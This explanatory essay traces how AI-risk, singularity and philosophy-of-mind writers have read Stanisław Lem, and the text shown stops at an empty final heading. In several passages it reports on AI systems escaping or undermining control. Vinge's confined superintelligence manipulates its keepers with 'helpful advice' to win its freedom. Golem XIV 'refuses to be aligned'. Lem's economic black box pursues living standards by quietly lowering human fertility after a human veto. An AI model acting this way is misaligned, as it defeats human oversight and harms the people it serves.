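# How AI Risk, Singularity and Philosophy-of-Mind Writers Have Read Stanisław Lem

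## Lem's writings on machine minds and their arrival in English

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist. Most English readers know him for *Solaris* (1961), a novel about scientists who cannot make contact with an ocean that covers a planet. From the 1950s on, he also wrote about whether people could build thinking machines, whether such machines would be conscious, and whether they would care about their builders. Philosophers of mind, writers on the technological singularity and people worried about advanced AI have since returned to these texts, and some of them credit Lem with anticipating their subject. His books reached English late and out of order, so judging that credit requires checking when each was first published and when it was translated.

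Lem grew up in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. The German occupation interrupted his medical studies, and as a Jew he survived it under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*. In 1946 he moved to Kraków and joined a science seminar whose organizer, Mieczysław Choynowski, had written to institutions in Canada and the United States begging for books. One that arrived was *Cybernetics* (1948) by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Lem knew almost no English and read it slowly with a dictionary, later comparing himself in an interview to Champollion working on the hieroglyphs. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018), a study of Lem's two main theoretical books, treats this reading as the starting point of both.

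### Cybernetics and the books that came out of it

Wiener defined cybernetics as the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and took the name from the Greek word for helmsman. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, registers the result, and uses the gap between the result and its target to correct the next action. Wiener came to the idea through wartime work on aiming guns at moving aircraft, and he and his colleagues noticed that the same mathematics described calculating machines and nervous systems. Homeostasis is the use of feedback to keep a system steady while its surroundings change, as a warm-blooded body does with its temperature. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat to show that a machine could do this too.

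Cybernetics probably appealed to the young Lem because he was interested in minds. If organisms and machines are both systems that process information, a mind might depend on how its parts are connected and hardly at all on what they are made of. Lem wrote directly about consciousness, which Wiener and his circle avoided, in a country where an official dictionary of philosophy still listed cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience in 1955. Readers at a publishing meeting had already complained that his early novel *The Magellan Nebula* smuggled in cybernetics under the invented name "mechaneuristics".

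*Dialogues* (1957) was Lem's first full treatment of machine minds. Its form and two speakers, the naive Hylas and the wise Philonous, come from the philosopher George Berkeley. They first discuss whether a man would live on if someone copied him atom for atom and the original died. Philonous argues that the copy would be identical to the original without being the same person. In later conversations they ask whether an electrical network could do what a brain does. Philonous thinks it could, and that moving a mind into such a network is the only way people could become immortal. Hylas fears that cleverer machines would come to dominate their makers. Philonous replies that people credit machines with too much power, and that the more likely danger is a society given over to thoughtless consumption.

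In the seventh dialogue, Lem extends the idea of feedback to the planned economy. A correction that arrives late tends to overshoot, so a system with slow feedback swings back and forth around its target. In a planned economy, information about what people need has to travel from the edges to the center, and orders have to travel back, so every decision the center takes over lengthens the loop. Lem compared a state run this way to an organism without reflexes, which would have to control its heartbeat and breathing by conscious effort and could do nothing else. He later looked back on the book with some embarrassment. Penguin Random House's page for *Dialogues* quotes him on the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" that cybernetics had given him.

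Seven years later, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem applied the same framework to the whole history of life. In his account, legs, shells, digestive systems and warm blood all help keep an organism in balance with its surroundings, and technology continues that work. He therefore treats biological and technical evolution as comparable, and thinks engineers can study the first for methods to use in the second. Lem was nonetheless critical of evolution as a designer. In *Evolution is not all that*, Zylinska (2013), the book's English translator, points to its last chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution", which describes the designer of all living things as opportunistic, short-sighted, wasteful and illogical. She adds that Lem portrayed evolution as a designer without a plan two decades before Richard Dawkins wrote of a blind watchmaker.

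Most of what Lem says about machine minds follows from that picture. Evolution produced the brain without understanding anything, so people might start a comparable process and get minds that no engineer could have designed in advance. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes Lem's summary of the argument, that the language of the chromosomes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". Lem did not expect the resulting minds to resemble people. He thought an electronic duplicate of a human brain was possible but that nobody would bother to make one. He was more interested in what he called the intelligence amplifier, a machine that would think far beyond human capacity. Such a machine is now called a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

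If evolution is a poor engineer, the human body can also be improved, and Lem called the deliberate redesign of the species "autoevolution". This idea is close to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Majewski, who calls roughly the same view "posthumanism", says it began as a movement in the United States in the 1980s and considers its similarity to Lem's project significant but accidental.

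The other works that later writers use are three works of fiction. *The Cyberiad* (1965) is a cycle of comic fables about Trurl and Klapaucius, robot inventors whose creations include an electronic poet and a miniature kingdom with subjects who may be able to suffer. *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971) consists mostly of reviews of nonexistent books, one of them about "personoids", Lem's word for conscious beings that exist only inside a computer. *Golem XIV*, whose first part appeared in 1973 and whose full text followed in 1981, presents the lectures of a military supercomputer that has lost interest in military affairs. Brown says the machine "refuses to be aligned". The phrase comes from AI safety, where a system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its builders intended.

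### The order of translation

| Work | Polish publication | English publication | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialogues* | 1957 | 2021 | 64 |
| *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | 2013 | 49 |
| *The Cyberiad* | 1965 | 1974 | 9 |
| *A Perfect Vacuum* | 1971 | 1978 | 7 |
| *Golem XIV* | 1973 (first part), 1981 (full text) | 1984, in *Imaginary Magnitude* | 11 from the first part |

The English dates for the fiction come from SF Encyclopedia. Michael Kandel translated *The Cyberiad* and *A Perfect Vacuum*, and Marc E. Heine translated *Imaginary Magnitude*. Some writers, including Brown, date the English *Summa* to 2014, but the University of Minnesota Press edition has a 2013 copyright. The later date probably comes from the paperback. In its catalog entry for *Summa Technologiae*, the Australian distributor NewSouth Books lists the hardback for April 2013 and the paperback for March 2014.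 *Dialogues* came last, in September 2021, when MIT Press published Peter Butko's translation with support from the Polish Book Institute (2021).

English readers thus had the fables for 39 years before they had the theory. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett included Lem's stories in *The Mind's I*, their 1981 anthology on the self, neither of his two cybernetic books had appeared in English. This was a large gap, since *Lem at Amazon*, on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, calls *Summa* the "mother-essay" from which most of his later essay books stem. *Summa* had already appeared in Russian in 1968, Hungarian in 1972 and German in 1974, and at least one Western critic worked from the Hungarian translation, as Leś (2015) notes in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* ("found in translation").

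Readers who knew only English had to rely on other people's accounts. *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (Jarzębski, 1977), published in *Science Fiction Studies*, described *Dialogues* as dealing with consciousness, copying persons and moving the work of a brain into a machine. Later, the literary scholar Peter Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel each translated fragments of *Summa*. Some of its ideas also reached readers through Lem's fiction. SF Encyclopedia describes parts of *Imaginary Magnitude* as developing *Summa*'s ideas about artificially heightened intelligence, so a reader in the 1980s could absorb much of the argument without knowing that the book existed.

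The fables are an unreliable guide to the theory, though. *Science Fiction Studies* published a group of articles to mark the translation of *Summa*, two of them by the literary scholars Wittenberg and N. Katherine Hayles. Hayles reads *Summa* and *The Cyberiad* as mirror images. Ideas that Lem scorns in *Summa* as too close to ungrounded science fiction became the basis of several *Cyberiad* stories, where he could play with their ethical side. A reader in 1974 who took such a story for Lem's considered forecast might have been crediting him with an idea he had rejected.

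### Lem's complaint

Lem resented the neglect of *Summa*. In "Thirty Years Later", a 1991 essay, he wrote that the book "sank without a trace", a remark Lee Billings quotes in Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014). Virtual reality, then new and much in the news, had prompted the essay. *Summa* has a chapter on "phantomatics", his name for machine-made illusions that the person inside cannot tell from the real world. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski had reviewed the book in 1964, praising its intellect but calling Lem a brilliant ideologist of technocracy who blended information with fantasy. In the essay, Lem reprinted long extracts to show which of them had been right. Kołakowski answered with a letter mocking the resentment of an overlooked prophet.

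Lem's claim to have anticipated the discussion of virtual reality had some merit. Electronic Book Review's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* accepts that his chapter clearly did so, and deplores the forgetfulness of those taking part in that discussion. Lem soon conceded that he had boasted too much, since the equipment of the 1990s was to phantomatics what a steam three-wheeler of 1769 is to a new Mercedes.

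"Without a trace" overstates how little notice *Summa* received in Poland. Majewski counts six press reviews of the first edition and six more across the next three, and a philosophical journal ran a discussion of the book in 1965. That is still little attention for such an ambitious work, though Leś suspects that the story of its neglect owes much to Lem's own appetite for attention. Lem had better reason to complain about the book's reception abroad. He told an interviewer that in the West only the Germans had dared to translate it, and no English translation appeared until after his death. He may have been partly to blame for that. Leś reports Hayles's account that Lem met proposals for a translation with bluster, doubted that Americans were up to the job, and seemed to expect a Hollywood-sized fee.

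Lem also resented George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of the idea of machine evolution, which he called decent work published thirty years after his own. Leś replies that Dyson was building on an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, so Butler had beaten Lem by a century.

### Anticipation, recognition and influence

Dyson's case shows how easily a claim to have been first turns into a claim to be owed something. Anticipation here means only that Lem said something before a later writer did. Two dates and a careful comparison of texts are enough to establish it, and it implies no contact between the writers. Billings found a clear instance in 2007 while reporting on the Singularity Summit, an annual meeting in San Francisco about machines overtaking people. At night he read the English fragments of *Summa* and found most of the topics he had heard discussed during the day. When he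 asked around, very few attendees knew the book or Lem. This was one journalist's informal poll, but it fits the translation dates.

Recognition means that a later writer notices the earlier text and says so, as Brown does when he credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. His best evidence is a passage in *Summa* on perceptrons, simple networks with random connections that learned to recognize digits and letters. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented them a few years before, and Lem's merit was to back them when most people thought explicitly programmed rules were more promising. Brown's essay is good evidence of how Lem looks to a reader in 2026, but it does not show that anyone who built neural networks had learned from Lem.

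Influence requires that a later writer thought or wrote differently because of Lem, and showing it takes another kind of evidence: a citation that contributes to the argument, a borrowed term, or the writer's own testimony. Lem's account of reading Wiener with a dictionary is good evidence that Wiener influenced him. Comparable evidence for Lem's influence on others is scarcer, but it exists. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* uses *Summa* to develop its own concept of technologies that change the course of the species over very long periods without making the world better in any straightforward way.

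## Simulated people in The Mind's I

Hofstadter and Dennett clearly recognized Lem's work in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), reprinting three of his pieces and commenting on each. The book has twenty-seven selections, including philosophy papers, dialogues, science fiction and an extract from Richard Dawkins on genes. The editors follow every selection but the last with a commentary headed "Reflections", in which they test the selection's ideas, often by changing some detail and asking whether the reader's verdict should change too. Only Lem, the logician Raymond Smullyan and Hofstadter himself have three selections each, according to the contents list of the 1982 Bantam reprint.

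In their introduction, the editors promote the view that the mind is a kind of software, "an abstract sort of thing" that does not depend on any particular body. Lem's fiction suited them because it is full of people who are made of unusual materials and whose neighbors doubt that they are people.

"The Princess Ineffabelle", from *The Cyberiad*, is the shortest of the three. King Zipperupus falls in love with a princess in a dream, and a wizard shows him a digital simulation in which she exists. The king is about to leave his own world for hers when he escapes the dream, disappointing the courtier who set the trap. The editors placed the story soon after Alan Turing's 1950 paper on what is now called the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who question it in writing cannot tell it from a human. According to a reader's notes on the anthology from book excerptise, Hofstadter praises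 the wit of Kandel's translation. The other two Lem pieces open the part titled "Created Selves and Free Will" and deal with the harder problem of what a maker owes the people he has simulated.

### The kingdom in the box

In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, the robot inventor Trurl lands on an asteroid and meets Excelsius, a tyrant who was thrown out by his subjects and demands his throne back. Trurl will not return real people to Excelsius, so he builds him a new kingdom in a glass-topped box, with towns, armies, poets and traitors, and shows him which knobs start wars and collect taxes. A year in the box takes about a minute outside. Trurl goes home pleased with himself, but his friend Klapaucius is appalled.

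Klapaucius's case against him comes out in the course of a quarrel. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. The processes in the box organize themselves. Trurl started them, but he does not move each figure by hand.
2. Trurl and Klapaucius are also nothing but moving electrons, physically speaking, and they experience those movements as fear, longing or thought.
3. Nobody can hand over his suffering for others to touch or weigh. A sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer.
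4. No proof can show that the people in the box only imitate pain, because the imitation is perfect.
5. Trurl has therefore given a tyrant power over creatures that can suffer, and this is a terrible crime.

Trurl first objects that the kingdom is only a model, a hundred million times smaller than a real civilization. Klapaucius asks how Trurl knows there are no civilizations a hundred million times larger than their own, and whether theirs would be a model if there were. For the inhabitants, a journey from the capital to a corner of the box takes months.

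Next Trurl says that the births and beheadings are not genuine, because they happen only as he programmed them. Klapaucius then makes him admit that the processes organize themselves. Self-organization distinguishes the box from a puppet theater, where the puppeteer causes every movement. But it does not show that anyone in the box feels anything, since a whirlpool organizes itself too.

Trurl's best objection is that electrons also move in phonograph records, so their movement in the box proves nothing. He is right that something can share a physical basis with a thinker and still not think. Klapaucius answers that a record will not run errands, beg for mercy or fall on its knees. This shifts his argument from what the box people are made of to what they do.

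The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that to suffer is to behave like a sufferer. Klapaucius supports it with a series of dolls. A crude wooden idol feels nothing, and neither, presumably, does a doll with a recording in its belly that groans when someone hits it. He thinks the pretense becomes real somewhere between these and dolls that beg, weep, bleed and fear death, but he does not say where. Another story in the anthology, Terrel Miedaner's "The Soul of the Mark III Beast", shows that even a simple machine can win over an onlooker. A scientist invites a visitor to smash a small machine that does little more than look for electric sockets. When she hits it, it whimpers like a baby and leaks red lubricating oil, and she cannot bring herself to finish it off. Her reaction is much better evidence about her than about the machine.

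The demand for proof also has a gap, because failing to prove that the box people feel nothing does not show that they feel something. Klapaucius could still say that it is wrong to give a sadist power over creatures that may well suffer, whether or not they do. That charge is more modest than the one he makes, but it would be enough to condemn Trurl. Trurl's defense makes things worse for him, since he admits that he ruled out any such proof in advance because a king who could tell that his subjects were puppets would not have enjoyed ruling them.

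The two friends fly back to put things right but realize they do not know how. Trurl is about to say that he will destroy the kingdom, but chokes on the word. He proposes an election, but Klapaucius points out that Trurl programmed the inhabitants to be lords or vassals, so he would have to rebuild their society first. Trurl asks where changing structures ends and tampering with minds begins, and Klapaucius has no answer. When they arrive, the box people have broken out, settled the asteroid and discovered atomic energy, and Excelsius is in orbit as their moon. None of this was in Trurl's program, so his claim that everything in the box happened only because he arranged it is false. A skeptic could still say that a species can do all this without feeling anything.

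### What personoids owe their maker

"Non Serviam", in *A Perfect Vacuum*, is a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who breeds simulated people called personoids in a mathematical environment. He can speed up or slow down their time, and he listens while they argue about whether anyone made them. The title means "I will not serve", words traditionally attributed to Lucifer.

The personoids can examine only their own world, and nothing in it settles whether they have a maker. Dobb, the professor who created them on a computer, does not reveal himself. They are thus in the position of human theologians, except that the reader knows their maker exists.

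A personoid named Adan treats the problem as one of fairness. An all-powerful maker could have made his creatures certain that he exists. If such a maker exists, he chose not to, so it would be unjust of him to reward those who believed and punish those who doubted. Adan concludes that personoids should work out how to treat one another without bringing a maker into it, and that they serve only themselves.

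Dobb, listening in, agrees that the personoids owe him nothing. He can multiply, divide or erase them, but he does not think this power earns him their love, gratitude or service. He could add an afterlife to the program and admit only believers, but he thinks that would be shameful. His reasoning goes further than Adan's because it would still hold if every personoid knew exactly who he was. Adan's argument depends on the personoids' uncertainty about their creator, and would lose much of its force if Dobb spoke to them.

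Dobb says much less about what he owes the personoids. Someone has to pay for the electricity, and one day the university will want the machine switched off, which will end their world. He promises only to put that day off for as long as he can, and he takes no pride in this. Unlike Trurl, who did not see that he had obligations until Klapaucius shouted at him, Dobb sees his from the start, but he can do hardly anything to meet them.

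The Reflections on "Non Serviam" compare this invented science with a real program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which conversed about colored blocks that a simulated robot arm moved around. According to Hofstadter and Dennett's reading list, *Further Reading* (1981), they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's joke that SHRDLU is a computer that dreams it is a robot, since there is no arm and there are no blocks. The list adds that such "toy worlds" resemble the personoids' world but are much smaller. The worlds also differ in kind, because personoids, unlike SHRDLU, have neighbors, so at least their beliefs about each other concern something that exists.

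In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this moral problem "mind crime", meaning harm that an AI might do to conscious beings inside its own computations. For example, it might simulate huge numbers of people in detail to learn how they behave and then delete them. Klapaucius makes a very similar charge against Trurl in *The Cyberiad*, which came out 49 years earlier. The similarity is the only basis for calling this a case of anticipation. Trurl wanted a lifelike kingdom, while Bostrom's AI would create its victims as a by-product of trying to predict something.

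### Searle's objection

The same part of the anthology includes Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), the best-known argument against Klapaucius's position. In it, Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. If told that a man had stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, the program could infer that he had not eaten it.

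Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

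He adds that people confuse simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet, and he sees no reason to treat a simulated mind differently. He argues that brains produce thought through their "causal powers", as mammary glands produce milk, and that another material might have the same powers but a program by itself does not.

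Searle accepts part of Klapaucius's claim about behavior. He writes that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we should stop. This is close to the position of Trurl, who knows how he set the parameters and thinks this knowledge cancels the evidence of the sobbing. Klapaucius would answer that anyone who looked inside Trurl's head would find only electrons there too. Searle, unlike Trurl, can reply that it matters which physical processes are at work and that brains have the right ones.

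Searle's objection fits some of Lem's stories better than others. Trurl calls the kingdom a simulator, but he also says that he made it by manipulating atoms, and its people end up building boats and putting a king into orbit. They have physical effects outside the box, which a simulated storm does not. On Searle's own terms, the box might hold a duplicate of a society, in which case he could agree that Trurl had committed a crime. The objection applies much more clearly to the personoids, who exist only as computation, so if Searle is right, Dobb does them no wrong by switching off his machine.

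### The editors' reply and the quarrel over it

The Reflections on Searle take up about ten pages, compared with about seven for the three Lem pieces together. The editors defend what Searle had called the systems reply, which says that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but the system he is part of does. Searle had already answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

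The editors object that no human being could do this. A program able to pass the Turing test would fill millions or billions of pages, and nearly all the understanding would be in those pages rather than in the man turning them. They think Searle makes the room persuasive by leaving its size vague. They then describe a machine for producing thought experiments. Its five knobs set the simulation's material, level of detail and physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" who carries it out, and the demon's speed. Searle's room uses paper, a human-sized demon and a very slow speed, so readers naturally identify with the man and forget the Chinese speaker he is simulating.

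The same knobs can describe Lem's box, with size set very low and speed very high. Klapaucius had already made the point about size when he asked whether a civilization stops being real if a much larger one exists. The story also includes the dispute over whose point of view to take, since Trurl looks at the box as its engineer while Klapaucius asks what life is like for the people inside. The editors say other selections in the book belong to the same family of thought experiments. That description fits Lem's stories, but it does not show that the idea of the knobs came from them.

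The editors use a case from the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that Searle is inconsistent. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to each other, so a tiny, very fast demon does it for them by tickling each one at the right moment. Searle had said that she would still understand, because her neurons keep their causal powers and only need some help. The editors reply that he is now considering the whole system and ignoring the demon, which he refuses to do in the Chinese room.

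Searle answered the editors in "The Myth of the Computer", his review of the anthology in The New York Review of Books (1982). He wrote that the woman has a working brain, while the systems reply is supposed to hold for a system of any material. This shows that he did not contradict himself, but it doesn't answer the editors' other complaint, that he gives no way to tell which things have the right causal powers. He granted that nobody could manage the feat of memory but called that irrelevant, because manipulating symbols, however many, does not supply their meaning.

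He also offered a new example, in which millions of old beer cans, worked by levers and windmills, bang together in the pattern of a thirsty person's neurons until one pops up bearing the words "I am thirsty". He said that, according to Hofstadter and Dennett, this contraption must be thirsty. Most readers will feel that it is not. Hofstadter and Dennett would say that this feeling comes from the choice of beer cans, and that a brain described one cell at a time would not sound thirsty either.

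Part of Searle's review was about a misquotation. The Reflections had him casually mentioning "a few slips of paper". He pointed out that he had never written this, and that the editors repeated it five times and built their case on it. Judging by the initials at the end, he blamed Hofstadter. Searle's paper has "bits of paper", as does a later text of the Reflections. But the correction does little damage to the editors' argument, since "bits of paper" is also an odd description of something that would fill a library.

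### Lem on the other side

The literary scholar Dagmar Barnouw (1983) reviewed the anthology for *Science Fiction Studies* in *"Melancholy Here Now"* and sided with Searle. She thought that a mind is the product of a body and a history, and that describing it as a program leaves both out. She found many of the Reflections of little use, especially Hofstadter's. She thought he picked at other writers' ideas without real curiosity, and gave his handling of Lem as an example.

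Barnouw admired Lem and wanted AI researchers to read *The Cyberiad* as a warning. She reads Trurl and Klapaucius as portraits of such researchers, fussy about logic and vague about psychology. They order a machine to "UNDERSTAND" without knowing what understanding requires, and are then baffled by the result. She connects this with the AI researcher Drew McDermott's complaint that his colleagues gave their programs flattering names and then believed them. Lem's comedy lends itself to this reading because Trurl, like researchers in many laboratories, builds first and thinks later.

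Barnouw's reading works less well for "The Seventh Sally," the story at the center of the anthology's Lem selections. She says that the two inventors never ask what it is like to be a man-made mind, but Klapaucius asks about little else in this story. He is a man-made mind himself, and he wants to know whether the people in the box feel the burden of labor and whether they know that they will die. A reader who agrees with Searle that no machine can think merely by running a program has to explain how Klapaucius, a robot, can be the more sensible party to the quarrel.

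Both sides could thus claim Lem, and the stories do not settle the dispute. Lem gave Klapaucius the better lines, but he also had Trurl use the phonograph record to find the weak point in Klapaucius's argument.

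## Lem compared with Good and Vinge, and cited in the debate on AI risk

The contributors to *The Mind's I* disagreed about whether a machine could have a mind. Writers on AI risk mostly leave that question open and ask what would happen if people built a machine smarter than themselves. Much of their thinking goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and several readers of *Summa Technologiae* have grouped Lem with them. Lem agreed with Good and Vinge that machines could outgrow human understanding, but he did not share the central step in their arguments.

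### Good's intelligence explosion

Good first made his argument in December 1958, in a lecture at IBM that the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once engineers had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one. At this point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it came near some critical size, and after that the world would soon have a great many exceedingly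 good ones.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good tightened this into a short deduction. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

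Good's argument rests mostly on his definition. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines, but it does not follow that the improvements come ever faster. If each new machine is twice as good at design and the next improvement is four times as hard to find, every step takes twice as long as the last and there is no explosion. Good says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. He also argues that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably get an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. That is a reason to expect the first such machine, but it doesn't show how fast later ones would follow.

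### Vinge's singularity

Vinge adopted Good's idea of runaway growth in intelligence and added a claim about what people can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, or people might become superhuman through very close links with computers or through biology. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.

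Vinge supports this with an analogy. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still, he argues, would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Beyond that point, which he called the singularity, the old models of the world no longer work.

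He did not think anyone could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, and a country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also did not think people could keep such a machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely, within a few years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He thought building rules into the machine would not help either, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

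Vinge wrote that Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The kind of machine Good described, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959 and conceded in 1965 that the human race might become redundant.

### Lem's amplifier

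Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, while Lem asks what happens when the exponential growth of science ends. The number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, and the number of scientists was also growing exponentially. At that rate, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Growth therefore had to slow, and Lem expected this to happen thirty to seventy years after he wrote. There would then be too few scientists to investigate everything that needed investigating, and a civilization that could not cope would have to abandon whole fields of research without knowing which ones mattered.

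Lem thought that an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis. One real way out was to build "ever greater" intelligence amplifiers, which would quickly surpass human scientists, but he attributed this idea to "many cyberneticists". His own suggestion, the boldest in this part of *Summa*, was an "information farm", which involved no superintelligence. It would extract knowledge from nature without passing it through any brain, human or electronic, much as heredity accumulates information in living things.

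Lem credited the idea of an intelligence amplifier to Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat. He compared it to a crane or a digger, which multiplies its driver's strength. If one machine can multiply muscle power a hundredfold, another might do the same for intelligence, turning an IQ of about 100 into one of 10,000. Lem considered this no less possible in principle than amplifying strength, but unlikely for the time being because engineers were busy with control systems for factories.

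The builder has to make something cleverer than himself, but if he writes the machine's program in advance, the program limits its intelligence. Lem proposes treating the amplifier as a "black box", a device whose users know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. He describes an experiment in which someone put iron powder in the water of ciliates, which are single-celled animals. They swallowed it with their food, and a magnet could then influence how they swam. The experimenter had a working system with an input and an output, built from parts he did not understand. People are black boxes too. A man who jumps over a ditch has solved a hard problem in mechanics, but he could not write down the equations.

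Lem was less sure than his admirers suggest that engineers could copy the way evolution made the jumper. He imagines a critic who objects that nature needed billions of years of trial and error, and that a technical evolution would take at least hundreds of thousands. Lem replies that he does not know the answer and that people will have to try every possible route.

Lem therefore agreed with Good and Vinge that machines could far exceed human intelligence, and he was more explicit than Good that nobody would need to understand how they worked. Unlike them, he does not describe machines designing their successors when he introduces the amplifier and the black box. He comes closest when he briefly mentions black boxes "that would become creators of Technology", but he immediately says that he has no ambition to fantasize about them.

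Lem's figures on science give a reason to doubt the loop. He says the number of scientists doubles every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty, so it takes eight times as many scientists to make twice as many discoveries. If machine researchers faced the same diminishing returns, Good's explosion might die out. Lem does not draw this conclusion, and it isn't certain, because an amplifier would be a better researcher, not just an additional one of ordinary ability.

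Vinge considered a similar slowdown. He wrote that if people could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, computers would stop improving, bringing a golden age and also the end of progress. Vinge thought this might happen if the singularity failed to arrive, whereas Lem saw it as the normal fate of a scientific civilization and looked for ways to escape it.

### The question of priority

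*Summa* came out in 1964, after Good's first paper and before his second. But Good finished a draft of the second in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so the two men were writing at about the same time. The English *Summa* also refers to 1966 as the present, so Lem must have revised at least part of it after the first edition. Any claim that he had a particular idea before the 1965 paper would therefore have to rest on the original Polish text. Good published the loop first, in 1959.

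Nothing indicates that either Lem or Good influenced the other. Lem names Ashby, Wiener and the British management theorist Stafford Beer, while Vinge names Good and the mathematician John von Neumann. Good's 1959 lecture also cites Ashby and discusses Rosenblatt's perceptrons at length, and Lem knew the work of both. These shared sources are enough to explain the resemblance.

### Prisco, Billings and Konior on Lem

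The futurist writer Giulio Prisco compared Lem with Vinge in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, a 2014 review of the English translation. He likened Lem's expectation that machines would bring "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today" to Vinge's idea of a point beyond which the future is unimaginable. But Prisco denied that Lem was an early singularity enthusiast, because Lem suspected that later generations might lose interest in such projects, as chemists lost interest in making gold. When he reprinted the review in his newsletter as part of *Strange consciousness*, he added that superintelligent AIs might resemble the ocean in *Solaris*, which may or may not be conscious.

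The passage does resemble Vinge, but Lem is explaining why machines will not revolt. He calls the fear of a revolt an old satanic myth and says that no amplifier will become an "Electronic Antichrist", because a machine's personality, if it had one, would be nothing like a human's. Lem's machines are hard to predict because they are so unlike people, whereas in Vinge's account people can no longer foresee the future because something smarter is moving too fast for them.

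Lem does describe at length the danger of machines that do as they are told. He imagines a black box that runs a country's economy to keep living standards high and steady. It calculates that population growth threatens them. A human board can veto its plans and stops it from putting a contraceptive in the water supply, so the box searches for another way to reduce births. It detects that births fall where people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, and promotes the medicine. The board tests the medicine on animals and finds nothing wrong. But the medicine causes a mutation that lowers fertility in combination with a second mutation, which is caused by a baldness drug that the test animals have not taken. The box has not concealed this effect, because it has no information about genes and has merely followed a correlation. AI safety researchers would call this misalignment, since the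 builders never meant the box to protect living standards by making people infertile.

Lem concludes that such machines should help people study society but never govern it, and that decisions "should always remain in human hands". This conflicts with Billings's reading of *Summa* in Nautilus, that humanity must, paradoxically, yield its agency to far more powerful minds to keep control of its fate. Billings is right that Lem saw superhuman machines as one way past the limits of human science, but Lem wanted them to produce knowledge and rejected the idea of handing them power. Billings is more convincing when he contrasts Lem's attitude with that of the people Billings met at the Singularity Summit. He writes that some of them saw the singularity as an investment opportunity, while for Lem it was more of a question mark.

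In an excerpt from her chapter in *Imagining AI*, the media theorist Bogna Konior (2023) presents Lem as a theorist of technology who takes a detached view of its role in human evolution and even discards human-centered ethics as irrelevant. She does not compare him with Good or Vinge. Lem partly supported her reading when he looked back on *Summa*, saying that he had left out the ethical side of future choices and that the book's hero was a perfectly rational "Constructor". But he opens the discussion that contains the black box story by saying it is time to bring in moral issues, and he concludes in favor of people governing themselves. Konior's description therefore fits his treatment of evolution better than his treatment of political power.

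### Whether Lem foresaw deep learning

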